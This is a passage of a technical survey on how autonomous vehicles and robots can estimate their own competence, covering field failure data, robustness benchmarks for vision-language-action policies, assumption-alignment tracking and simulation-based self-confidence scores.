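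Waymo had seen a similar failure with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing lights, then set off again before the bus had turned its lights off or retracted its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 cars. After the fix, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded at least 24 more violations, Self Driving Cars 360 reported. NHTSA opened an investigation in November 2026 into whether the fix had failed, and Claims Journal reported that most of the violations under review happened after the fix.

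A different mistake led Waymo to recall 3,791 cars in May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads, a car could detect a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, slow down, and keep going. The software had a sign of danger, so a more cautious rule about when to stop could have helped without better sensing. As an interim fix, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps to keep the cars out of bad conditions.

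All these failures could occur within a vehicle's operational design domain. Companies report on the federal crash form whether the vehicle was inside its domain, and Waymo answered yes for a freeway crash it reported in May 2026, as reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). That record doesn't establish who was at fault, and a yes can't rule out a broken assumption that the domain doesn't list, as with the sidewalk robot and the glass shelter.

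### Failure counts from the field

Earlier robots broke down so often that unusual conditions were only part of the problem. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot used in search and rescue or military settings. One study covered the response at the World Trade Center in 2001, another followed 13 robots over two years, and the other eight were military field tests. The average time between failures was 6 to 20 hours.

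If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of completing a mission of t hours without one is e^(−t/m), where m is the average number of hours between failures. A four-hour mission has about a 51% chance of finishing without a failure when m is 6, and about 82% when m is 20, so a dispatcher would want to know m for each robot. But assuming a constant rate would be wrong for a robot that fails more often on rubble than on a dry floor.

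The main source of failure differed between studies. Effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, caused half of the failures in one study, while the control system caused 54% in another. Carlson and Murphy's list of common causes includes limited wireless range, too little bandwidth for video and platforms designed for a narrow range of conditions. The last is the gap between design and deployment, and the wireless problems may often be another form of it. However, a motor can wear out even in the conditions it was designed for, so the overall failure rate is an upper limit on the rate of failures due to unexpected conditions, and may be well above the actual rate.

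In the June 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, 23 teams each had an hour to complete eight tasks in a mock disaster area, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, cutting through a wall and climbing stairs. The teams knew the types of task in advance and had practised them, but only three completed all eight.

*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Atkeson et al., 2018) collects the teams' own accounts of what went wrong. Some failures involved small differences from practice. The winning team, from KAIST in South Korea, reported problems caused by a drill bit that was longer than expected. A Japanese team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it stepped off the rough terrain. Human operators controlled much of what the robots did, and their mistakes also caused failures, even among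 the best teams, so the scores measure the robot and its operators together. Each team had at most two official runs, so the scores also provide little evidence of how often any one problem would recur.

Waymo now has a far larger fleet than any of these studies covered, and it says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This is consistent with its defect reports. According to the company, none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury, so a crash count would have missed all of them. Average safety doesn't measure the gap between design and deployment, because a fleet can do very well overall when most of its driving is in familiar conditions.

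### Why takeover counts are a weak measure

When companies test automated vehicles with a safety driver, the driver can take control. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) announced an annual report covering these takeovers, along with more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The number of takeovers per mile may not reliably measure how often the software encounters conditions it cannot handle.

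The first problem is that the rate depends on where the cars drive. Suppose safety drivers take over once per 10,000 miles on familiar roads and 20 times per 10,000 miles on unfamiliar ones. A company that does a tenth of its driving on unfamiliar roads has

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9

takeovers per 10,000 miles. If it reduces that share to a fiftieth, the rate drops to 1.38. The published figure has more than halved, but the software hasn't changed and neither has its performance on unfamiliar roads.

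The rate also depends on the safety drivers. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have managed, while a relaxed one may let it continue and avoid an accident only by luck. After a takeover, nobody observes what the car would have done, though a company can try to reconstruct it in simulation. If the driver misses a danger, there is no takeover to count. A car that confidently enters a closed lane could therefore look better on this measure than one that hands over control at the first cone.

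Takeovers by a safety driver are an especially poor measure for agents that estimate their own competence, because a good self-estimate should sometimes lead to more requests for help. A useful record would separate the car's requests from the driver's interventions, and would give the conditions, the car's own estimate and the probable outcome if nobody had stepped in. Cars without a safety driver have no such takeovers. Remote staff may help these cars, but giving advice remotely is different from taking the wheel.

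### Changing one condition at a time

In a simulator, researchers can repeat a task and change only the camera or the lighting. LIBERO, the set of simulated manipulation tasks on which π0.5 scored 91%, normally tests a policy in scenes very similar to its training demonstrations. Two extensions from 2025 test policies in scenes that differ more from the demonstrations.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven conditions in *LIBERO-Plus*: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the arrangement of objects and the image noise. They tested several vision-language-action models, including OpenVLA and π0, which preceded π0.5. The table gives approximate success rates for five of the changes. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with an improved training method.

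| Condition | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 77% | 94% | 97% |
| Camera moved | 1% | 14% | 56% |
| Lighting changed | 8% | 85% | 89% |
| Layout changed | 29% | 69% | 74% |
| Instruction reworded | 23% | 59% | 80% |
| Robot starts in a different position | 4% | 6% | 32% |

On the standard test, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT are almost equal, but when the camera is moved, one succeeds about four times as often as the other. A buyer who saw only the standard scores could not predict this. π0's success rate falls by 9 percentage points when the lighting changes and by 80 when the camera moves, so a single correction for "unfamiliar conditions" can't give it a good estimate of its own competence.

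These policies struggle when the camera is moved, probably because they learn to move the arm according to where things appear in the image. If the camera shifts, the same cup appears in a different place and the learned movement is wrong. Different lighting doesn't change where the cup appears. Unusual starting positions also cause trouble, perhaps because the demonstrations contain few examples of how to reach the object from there.

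Fei and colleagues found that the models scored well on reworded instructions because they often ignored the instruction altogether. When a scene always goes with the same task in training, a policy can learn to respond to the scene alone, so rewording the instruction makes little difference. Testing whether a policy understands instructions requires asking for a different task in the same scene.

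*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models by changing the objects, their starting positions, the instruction and the surroundings in LIBERO tasks. Models that scored over 90% on standard LIBERO could fall to 0% under these changes. Some kept making the learned grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and nonsense instructions did not change their behaviour either. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models relied on memorised movements and layouts.

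Some changes, such as dimmer light, leave the correct action the same, while others, such as a new position for a bowl, require a different one. A policy that has memorised a movement may handle dimmer light well but fail when the bowl is moved. Averaging results over both kinds of change can hide this failure.

Newer policies have closed part of the gap. Averaged over all seven changes in LIBERO-Plus, success was about 16% for OpenVLA, 54% for π0 and 70% for OpenVLA-OFT, which is about 61, 40 and 27 percentage points below their results on the standard test. A substantial gap remained for π0.5, a newer policy, which lost 24 and 37 points on two extended versions of LIBERO in the 2026 figures given in the first section. Those versions have a different mix of changes, so the losses aren't directly comparable with those on LIBERO-Plus.

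### Robots in simulated and real homes

Mao, Cao and colleagues set a much harder test in *RobotAgentBench* (October 2026). They reconstructed a real home in a simulator and expanded it into 50 layouts, where a two-armed robot on wheels had to do household jobs, from hanging a hat on a rack to preparing for guests. Separate tests covered handling objects, finding out what needed doing, using context, recovering from a failure and coping with disturbances. In one disturbance, somebody moves a coffee machine while the robot is pouring beans into it.

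The best of the 11 learned policies, InternVLA-A1.5, averaged 18.0 out of 100 across the five tests, and π0.5 averaged 11.9. In open-ended scenarios, where the robot had to work out for itself which jobs to do, no learned policy scored more than 2.0. When a policy started from a viewpoint that was rare in its demonstrations, it often moved erratically instead of exploring the room. InternVLA-A1.5 made no useful progress for 88% of its time in open-ended scenarios.

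Mao and colleagues also tested coding agents, language models that write and run programs to control the robot. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, averaged 31.0. It reached 48.5 when it could also call on InternVLA-A1.5, a learned policy, for movements that the policy did better. For instance, Codex's code would bring the gripper close to an object, and the policy would complete the grasp. The policy then starts from a position it can handle, which addresses one of the weaknesses in the LIBERO-Plus results. In open-ended scenarios, however, the combination scored only 15.4.

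These scores measure competence under varied conditions, but the gap between designed and encountered conditions is harder to extract from them. InternVLA-A1.5 scored 44.2 on coping with disturbances but only 11.3 on ordinary handling of objects. The disturbances presumably didn't cause the higher score. The disturbance test used six task variants and the handling test used 26 tasks, so the disturbed tasks may have been easier. To measure the effect of moving the coffee machine, researchers would need the score on the same task with the machine left in place.

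A separate comparison does match tasks between simulation and a physical home, with the same number of training demonstrations for each environment. The scores below are out of 100.

| System | Five-test average, simulated | Five-test average, real | Open-ended, simulated | Open-ended, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
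| Codex | 34.2 | 31.9 | 8.7 | 6.0 |

OpenWAM-Alpha is a world-action model, which learns to predict how a scene will develop and how to act in it. All three systems did worse in the real home, but their ranking on the five-test average did not change. The largest single drop was in InternVLA-A1.5's score for coping with disturbances, which fell from 42.7 to 30.0. Mao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to more complex physical contact and more visual clutter.

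Several scores went up in the real home, such as Codex's score for recovering from failures, which rose from 24.1 to 25.0. Differences that small may be due to chance. Each system made 30 attempts per task, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points for a task with a 50% success rate. Averaging over several tasks reduces the error, but probably not enough to make a one-point difference meaningful.

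The real-home results also come from a home the designers already knew. The simulator copied it, and the training data included demonstrations from the real environment, so an unfamiliar kitchen would probably be harder for the robot.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Most of the publicly available field evidence comes from parties with a stake in it. Waymo wrote its own defect reports and chose which events to count, and companies fill in the federal crash form themselves. The evidence of further school-bus violations in Austin is more persuasive because the school district kept its own record. Bias can also make failures seem more common than they are, since dramatic failures get more press coverage and a paper that finds a policy collapsing under a small change is more likely to get attention than one that finds no such effect.

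Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate without a count of how often the robots met the same conditions. Waymo's November report lists 11 closed-lane events or vehicles between 1 October and 9 November. That is a failure rate of about 1.1% if its cars met 1,000 closed lanes in that time, but 0.011% if they met 100,000. Miles travelled are a poor substitute for this count. Coco said that its robots had travelled more than a million miles before one hit a bus shelter, but the number of glass shelters they had passed would have been more useful.

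Judging a fix requires the same number. Suppose an updated fleet passes n closed lanes without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so with 95% confidence, the rate is no higher than about 3/n. If the closures are independent and typical of those to come, a company would need to pass about 3,000 without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and a few weeks without failures may not include that many closures.

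Controlled tests have denominators, since the researchers know how many attempts they ran. What they lack is the frequency of each change in actual use. OpenVLA-OFT's average of 70% under the changes in LIBERO-Plus gives each type of change a weight that its creators chose. Take a factory arm with a fixed camera, where unusual lighting affects a fifth of attempts and nothing else varies. With the LIBERO-Plus success rates, it would succeed in

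0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 89% ≈ 95%

of attempts. A home robot that starts from an unfamiliar position half the time would succeed in about 65%. The benchmark's average is a bad forecast for the factory arm and a slightly optimistic one for the home robot.

There is also a trade-off between explaining a failure and reproducing the conditions of use. Changing only the camera isolates the camera's effect but misses combinations like the wet pavement and slow processor in the previous section. Mao and colleagues varied layout, lighting, clutter and starting positions together, which is closer to a real home. But when a robot fails under those conditions, you can't tell from the score which change was responsible.

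Developers can also train for a published test. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations that included the changes they test. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from about 56% to 93%, which is useful to anyone whose camera might move. With a different starting position, its success rate stayed at around 30%. Once a change is in the training data, it is part of the design conditions, and a buyer can no longer use a good score on it to judge how the policy will respond to something its developers did not anticipate.

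## Checking design assumptions while the robot works

A robot can test some of its designers' assumptions while it works. Investigators identified the false assumptions behind Ingenuity's crash after its last flight, but during the flight its software could have compared the number of ground features its camera was tracking with the number it needed. Assumption-alignment tracking (AAT) combines many such checks into an estimate of the robot's own competence. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced AAT with a simulated navigation robot. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) developed it further and added two more test systems, one of them a real robot arm.

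### From assumptions to a probability

The simulated robot has to cross a maze and reach its charger before a time limit. A camera looks down on the maze from above. One part of the software turns each image into a map, another plans a path, and a third drives the wheels. AAT adds six steps:

1. The designers list what each part of the software assumes. The mapper assumes that the camera image is up to date and that nothing but the robot is blue. The planner assumes that nothing else in the maze moves. The list also covers outputs, such as a map that stays consistent from one image to the next.
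2. They write a checker for each assumption. This is a small program that returns true or false, or a number, at every time step. The navigation robot has 23.
3. They add progress checkers, which measure how the task is going. The navigation robot has one for its average speed and one for the share of the distance it has covered. These are a catch-all, since a false assumption that slows the robot affects them even if nobody listed it.
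4. The agent smooths the readings of the assumption checkers, so that a single noisy reading matters less. Each new value is 70% the latest reading and 30% the previous smoothed value. If a reading jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed value goes to 0.7, then 0.91, then 0.97.
5. The agent searches its records of past runs for the moments with the most similar readings. Gautam and colleagues used the 15 nearest.
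6. The agent uses what happened after those moments to rescale the planner's forecast.

The planner's forecast is the time the rest of the task would take if every assumption held. For the navigation robot, this is four seconds per path segment plus 1.2 times the time needed to cover the distance at top speed. For example, the forecast for a 150-metre path with five segments and a top speed of 6 m/s is 20 + 30 = 50 seconds.

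The formula for the rescaled forecast is

predicted total time = t + η × R,

where t is the time elapsed, R is the planner's forecast for the rest of the task, and η is the slowdown that followed a similar moment in the past. Suppose the planner once forecast another 50 seconds when 80 had passed, and the robot finished at 180 seconds. The rest of the task took 100 seconds instead of 50, so η for that moment is 2.

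Each similar moment gives a prediction, and closer matches get more weight. In the example below, 60 seconds have passed, the planner forecasts another 50, and the limit is 150 seconds.

| η | Weight | Predicted total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 60 + 1.2 × 50 = 120 s | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 60 + 2 × 50 = 160 s | No |
| 4 | 0.2 | 60 + 4 × 50 = 260 s | No |

The weights of the predictions within the limit add up to 0.5, so the robot estimates its chance of success at 50%. The planner alone would have predicted a finish in 110 seconds, well within the limit. If the dispatcher extended the limit to 170 seconds, the estimate would rise to 80%, even though the robot and the maze would be the same.

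The 2022 version multiplied both the elapsed and remaining time by η. The later formula rescales only the remaining time, which is still uncertain.

### Three test systems

Cao and colleagues tested the method on the navigation robot, on a robot in a grid maze and on a Sawyer robot arm that had to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table. The grid maze is a Markov chain, so its transitions are random, as in an MDP. The maze robot plans its route from assumptions about the layout, the available moves, how reliable those moves are and the rewards. Some of these assumptions can be wrong.

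| System | Competence standard | Training runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated navigation | Reach the charger within 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the maze | 82, in two mazes | 82, in two other mazes |
| Markov-chain maze | Reach the goal within set numbers of moves and collisions | 1,650, with at most one wrong component in the assumed world | 1,500, with two wrong components |
| Sawyer arm | Arrange the blocks within 300 seconds | 30, of which 20 had altered camera settings | 30, of which 20 had altered camera settings |

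In the navigation runs, the researchers added noise or distortion to the camera image and changed the speed of the wheels or made them pull to one side. The robot took longer when the checkers detected more violations per unit of time. The correlations in the four mazes were 0.78, 0.87, 0.80 and 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Some of these faults were severe, so the relationship could be weaker for a robot whose faults are mostly mild.

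On all three systems, AAT was good at ranking successful runs above failed ones by halfway through the allotted time. It did so much earlier for the navigation robot and the Sawyer arm, where its estimates were already informative at the start of the task. Their cameras show the whole maze or table at once, so the checkers can detect a bad image or a missing block immediately. The robot in the grid maze senses only its immediate surroundings and has to move around before its checkers have much information.

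Assumption checkers were responsible for most of the estimates' early accuracy. With progress checkers alone, the estimates were much worse in the first half of a navigation or block task, though they caught up later. This is because a robot that has barely started has made little progress whether or not it will succeed.

The three test sets differ in how far they depart from the training data. The Sawyer arm faced new arrangements of blocks but the same kind of camera problem, and the navigation robot faced new mazes but the same kinds of fault. The grid maze is a better test of unfamiliar conditions because it had two components wrong at once, while in training each had been wrong only by itself.

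### When conditions change midway

Cao and colleagues also changed the conditions partway through six runs. In one navigation run, they added camera noise after 60 seconds. The assumption checkers detected it immediately, and an estimate based on them alone fell at once. An estimate based only on progress checkers stayed high for a long time because the robot had been doing so well. In another run, the camera was noisy for the first 60 seconds and then clear. The assumption checkers again responded quickly, but the progress checkers were slow to reflect that the robot could now succeed.

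Sixty seconds into a third navigation run, the researchers made the wheels pull so hard to one side that the robot drove in circles. The checkers detected the violations, but the agent kept predicting success for a substantial time before its estimate began to fall. The strength of the pull was −4.5, whereas in the training runs it had ranged from −2 to 2. The most similar past moments presumably came from milder faults, after which the robot had often arrived in time. So an agent can detect a false assumption and still predict its effect poorly.

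In the grid maze, extra walls appeared at the 15th move. A checker detected them one move later, and the estimate based on assumption checkers dropped. It recovered after two moves because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. From about the 29th move, the robot kept hitting a wall. None of the assumption checkers covered collisions, so the estimate based on them didn't respond until the 36th move. A progress checker that counted collisions responded much sooner.

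In one of two such runs with the Sawyer arm, the researchers altered the camera's hue and brightness after 54 seconds, and all the estimates fell quickly because the training data included similar settings. In the other run, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it. The assumption checkers kept predicting success because the checker for a stationary world malfunctioned and the training data contained nothing like this. The progress checkers registered the failed grasps, and an estimate that used both kinds of checker gave a high probability of failure within 30 to 40 seconds. The person stopped after a minute, and the arm finished in time. The combined estimate recovered faster than the one based on progress alone.

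Six runs are too few to show how often each kind of checker fails, but they show why a designer would want both. Assumption checkers can respond before performance suffers, provided somebody listed the right assumption, the checker works and the training data include similar situations. Progress checkers depend less on foresight, but they respond only after damage has accumulated.

### Too many assumptions to list

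Israelsen and colleagues object that AAT's designers would struggle to list and test every assumption. Their warning about how much computing such checks require also applies here. The navigation robot supports the first objection, since it is a simple machine in a flat maze, yet it needed 23 assumption checkers and these still left gaps.

Cao and colleagues built no checker for the assumption that the navigation robot's camera was in the expected place and pointing the right way. For the Sawyer arm, they built none for camera calibration, which is difficult to check in real time, or for the assumption that the planner's output was reasonable. The missing camera checkers matter because many other checkers use the same images. If someone knocks a camera sideways, the map could be wrong but consistent from one image to the next.

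Designers often don't write their assumptions down in a form that a program could test. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines under computer control. They found that precise, testable statements were rare. Over half of the labels they assigned concerned the mathematical model of the system, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Few assumptions were specific to neural networks, even for systems that used them. One of the better examples limits how many measurements a sensor may miss in any window of a given length, which a program can check by counting the missed measurements.

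Writing the checkers also takes work. The navigation robot's own software was about 1,100 lines of code, and AAT added more than 2,700. Lines of code measure the designers' effort rather than computing power, so this doesn't settle the second objection, but it is still a lot of effort that could have gone into a better robot. Cao and colleagues suggest that some of it may be worthwhile, as writing tests is in ordinary programming, because designers who have to spell out their assumptions may find mistakes.

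A shorter list of checkers may be enough. When Gautam and colleagues used only some of the navigation checkers, every subset they tried ranked runs well once the robot was 10% of the way through its task. Violations tend to occur together; camera noise, for instance, often made the robot's wheels seem faulty too. The sensor checkers were particularly useful for the effort it took to write them. But every combination of faults tested included a camera setting, which favours sensor checkers. They might do poorly on their own on a robot with a reliable camera and worn wheels.

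Overlapping checkers also help when one of them is wrong. In one run with the Sawyer arm, the lighting changed slightly by accident, and the checkers for brightness and the state of the table reported violations, but other checkers still found all nine blocks. The agent continued to predict success, and the arm finished in just under a minute.

The progress checkers are the main way to deal with assumptions that nobody listed, because they work without anyone knowing why the robot is slow. They can't help with a failure that shows no signs beforehand. For example, a delivery robot heading for a glass bus shelter covers the expected distance at the expected speed until it collides.

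AAT allows for robots that succeed despite a false assumption, because η is based on the results of past runs and can be close to 1 despite several violations. An agent that only counted violations could not account for these successes. Israelsen and colleagues prefer to do without a list of assumptions and have the agent simulate outcomes with its own model of the task, as the next section describes.

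### Estimating whether the estimate is right

The run with the damaged wheels suggests a further check. If the current readings are unlike anything in the records, the agent should put less trust in its own prediction. Cao and colleagues, in the study whose calibration results appear in the first section, built a second-level assessment that can take this into account. The original estimate predicts success if its probability is above 50% and failure otherwise. A second model then estimates the chance that this prediction is correct, using four features:

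- the average distance between the current readings and the most similar past ones
- the probability that the first estimate gave to the outcome it predicted
- the time elapsed as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task that the robot has completed

The second model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It is trained on runs that the first model did not train on, where the researchers know which of the first model's predictions came true. Because this requires extra data, Cao and colleagues also tested giving the same data to the first model instead.

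| Model | Navigation AUROC | Navigation ECE | Sawyer AUROC | Sawyer ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First estimate with extra data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second-level assessment | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The two AUROC figures in the Sawyer results, 0.774 and 0.948, measure different abilities, so the higher second figure does not show an improvement. The first measures the ability to rank successful runs above failed ones, and the second measures the ability to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones. An agent could be good at recognizing which of its predictions are likely to be wrong and still be mediocre at predicting success.

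A dispatcher can use the second-level figures directly. If the first model predicts success and the second gives that prediction a 60% chance of being correct, the dispatcher has good reason to wait for more evidence. The ECE of 2.6% suggests that these percentages are well calibrated, at least under the test conditions.

No single feature was enough. On the navigation task, the AUROC was 0.939 with all the features but only 0.567 to 0.686 with one. Leaving out only the distance to past readings lowered it to 0.913, and on the Sawyer arm from 0.948 to 0.912. That feature might help more in unfamiliar conditions, but this experiment couldn't show it because Cao and colleagues drew the training and test data from the same set of conditions. They also did not include a fault as far outside the records as the wheels that pulled at −4.5.

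A second-level assessment also relies on the original checkers. If an unlisted problem doesn't change their readings, the distance to past runs stays small, and the second model has no basis for flagging the first as unreliable.

### Learning without breaking the robot

AAT learns from runs in which assumptions failed, and on a real robot those can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot* (Cao, Crandall and colleagues, 2023) trained models on checker readings from normal runs only. Each model draws a boundary around the normal readings and measures how far outside it a new reading falls. Across four algorithms, the AUROC for telling normal from abnormal conditions was 0.959 to 0.968 on the navigation task and 0.893 to 0.932 on the Sawyer arm. These are the best scores after the researchers tuned each algorithm's settings, so a designer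 with no abnormal data to tune on might get lower scores.

Such a model could have raised an alarm about the damaged wheels without having seen a wheel fault before. However, it detects unusual conditions rather than likely failure. The navigation robot took 96 seconds on average in normal conditions and 105 when its speed was wrong, but 254 with a noisy camera and 300 when the wheels also pulled to one side. An agent that stopped for every abnormal reading would give up many tasks it could have finished only a few seconds late.

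The researchers therefore suggest collecting a few examples of each fault, enough to recognise its type and look up its usual effect. In a preliminary test, they compared readings from a run to one earlier example of each of three kinds of fault. When they added camera noise, the readings moved closer to the two examples that included it, but not to the example with the wrong speed.

Checkers can also help a person understand a low estimate. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) describes a simulated block-arranging robot that recalculated its chance of success with one reading reversed. The robot put its chance at about 5% and reported that it would be 75% if the blocks were in a position it could grip. A few steps later they were, and the estimate rose to about 75%. A dispatcher could act on such a message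 without studying a list of checkers, though the researchers have not yet tested these messages on users.

These explanations need some caution because reversing one reading changes only the input to a statistical model, not the actual conditions. Violations often occur together, so the altered readings may form a combination that no past run contained. Fixing the one fault might then help much less than predicted.

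### Monitors for specifications and learned software

Other researchers write their checks in formal logic. A specification might require a robot to stay at least half a metre from any obstacle and to reach its charger within 150 seconds. *RTAMT* (2025) presents a software library that turns such specifications into monitors, using a logic for signals that change over time. These monitors can measure how close the robot came to breaking a rule as well as whether it did. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, says runtime monitoring can handle more complex systems than a full mathematical check but gives weaker guarantees. Some monitors also forecast violations. But a monitor usually reports on a rule, so the agent still needs something like η to estimate its chance of finishing the task from that report.

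Standard tools could cut the effort of writing checkers. Cao and colleagues propose that widely used robot software, such as the Robot Operating System (ROS), come with a list of its assumptions and suitable checkers. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) covers monitoring and enforcement for "actions" in ROS 2, which are longer jobs that one program sends to another. This gives developers a place to attach checkers, but someone still has to decide what to check.

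AAT also requires designers to know how the software works, which is a problem if they bought it from someone else. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) treats the software as a black box. Its robot patrols a labyrinth, and each area has an uncertainty that falls while the robot observes it and rises otherwise. Before the mission, the method computes a set of conditions that the system should never leave if it is working properly. Because this is hard for a large space, the method computes a small set for each area, and the robot checks all the sets as it works. Most of the computing therefore happens before the mission, which partly addresses the concern about how much is needed during it. However, the monitor relies on assumptions of its own, including that the areas are independent in certain ways.

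Learned policies are harder to monitor because they may have no separate parts whose assumptions a designer could list. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes specifications based on embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent images. A monitor can then check whether the current image's embedding is close to that of an example of a desired or forbidden situation. The paper acknowledges that closeness between embeddings may not match the distinction that matters. For example, an image of a clear pavement and one of the same pavement behind glass could have very similar embeddings.

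A correct check doesn't help if it comes too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for each assumption they monitor, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold for an alarm, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the problem. It also warns that monitors can fail because of stale data, wrong thresholds or too many alerts. The sidewalk robot from the second section, for example, needs 1.45 metres to stop from 2.2 metres a second. If two of its sensors begin to disagree when it is two metres from a pane of glass, a checker has about a quarter of a second to raise the alarm.

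## Predicting success from the agent's own model of the task

A planning agent chooses actions using a model of its task, and it can simulate runs in the same model to predict how well those actions will work. Israelsen and colleagues take this approach in their Factorized Machine Self-Confidence framework. Each simulated run reflects the combined effect of the model's assumptions, so nobody has to list them.

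The framework has five factors, each concerned with a different part of the agent's decision-making. The examples below are for the doughnut truck.

| Factor | What it assesses | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | Whether the agent has turned the user's wishes into the right task and rewards | The dispatcher wants the truck to avoid potholes, but the rewards cover only time and capture |
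| Model validity | Whether the model's predictions match what the agent observes | The gang is faster than the model predicts |
| Solver quality | Whether the solver has found a good policy for this model | The planner looks three turns ahead on a road network that requires twenty |
| Expected outcome | Whether the policy is likely to meet the competence standard | The only road to the goal goes past the gang |
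| Past experience | How this agent, or a similar one, did on similar tasks | The gang has ambushed other trucks on this route |

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) develops only solver quality and expected outcome in full. For both, it assumes that the agent understands the user perfectly and has a perfect model of the task. Neither assumption is likely to be true in conditions the agent's designers didn't expect.

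### Simulating the outcome

The expected total reward that an MDP agent already calculates is a poor measure of its competence. A route that always totals 160 has the same average as one that totals 500 80% of the time and −1,200 the other 20%, but a dispatcher would judge them very differently. Designers can also double every reward without changing what the agent does, so a total of 160 has no fixed meaning.

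Israelsen and colleagues therefore compare the full range of results with a standard that the evaluator sets separately:

1. The evaluator chooses the minimum acceptable result.
2. The agent simulates its policy many times in its own model and records the result of each run.
3. It calculates U, the average excess above the standard, counting runs below the standard as zero.
4. It calculates L, the average shortfall below the standard, counting runs above it as zero.
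5. It combines the two into a score, (Uᵏ − Lᵏ)/(Uᵏ + Lᵏ), where k sets how steeply the score changes when U and L are nearly equal.

With k set to 1, the score is (U − L)/(U + L). It is −1 if every run falls short, 1 if every run exceeds the standard, and 0 if the average excess equals the average shortfall.

Suppose the standard is 0, and the model gives a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 20. Then U = 0.7 × 10 = 7 and L = 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the score is 1/13, or about 0.08. The agent will probably meet the standard, but its score is only just above neutral because the possible loss is twice the possible gain.

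If the true chance of the gain is 50%, U should be 5, L should be 10 and the score should be −0.33. The agent can't detect this because it simulates with its own wrong model, so it still gets 0.08. Running another 10,000 simulations would reduce the random error in that figure but not the error caused by the wrong model.

The score is harder to test because it is not a probability. A simpler version counts only how often runs meet the standard, not by how much. In the example, this version gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. When k is 1, it equals 2p − 1, where p is the predicted chance of success, so a dispatcher can recover the 70% and check such predictions for calibration.

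The version based on U and L reflects the size of gains and losses, but it can still give the same score to policies that differ in important ways. An even chance of gaining or losing 1 scores 0, and so does an even chance of gaining or losing 100. A policy certain to beat the standard by 1 gets the same perfect score as one certain to beat it by 1,000.

The choice of standard also matters a lot. The table shows scores for the two routes from the first section, using the model's 20% chance of capture on the direct road.

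| Route | Predicted total reward | Score with standard 0 | Score with standard −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct road | 500 (80%) or −1,200 (20%) | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Detour | −100 (certain) | −1 | 1 |

The detour's score goes from the worst possible to the best when the evaluator accepts a slower delivery. A single score could therefore mislead a dispatcher who hasn't thought carefully about the standard. Israelsen and colleagues suggest calculating the score for a range of standards, which would reveal the jump.

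They tested the score on simulated doughnut deliveries, with a standard of 0. To meet it, the truck had to reach its goal in about ten steps without being caught. In one set of 10,000 runs, the gang caught the truck slightly more than half the time, and the score was below 0. The truck used the best policy for its model, so the low score reflected the difficulty of the task. Across three road networks, with 1,000 runs on each, the score was lowest where capture was unavoidable and highest where the truck had several escape routes.

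These experiments show that the score changes as expected with the difficulty of the simulated task, but they don't test it in a world that differs from the model. Total reward is also an imperfect measure of competence here, because the truck loses points for every step on the road. A truck that evades the gang for a long time gets a low total, even though evasion is part of the job. Separate scores for delivery time and avoiding capture would show the truck's competence more clearly.

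### Judging the solver

A low outcome score can mean that the task is hard or that the agent has planned badly. Israelsen and colleagues also simulated the road network with several escape routes using a policy from a solver that had stopped too early. Every run fell below the standard, so the score was −1. The score was correct for this policy, but a dispatcher might have blamed the roads when the truck only needed more time to plan.

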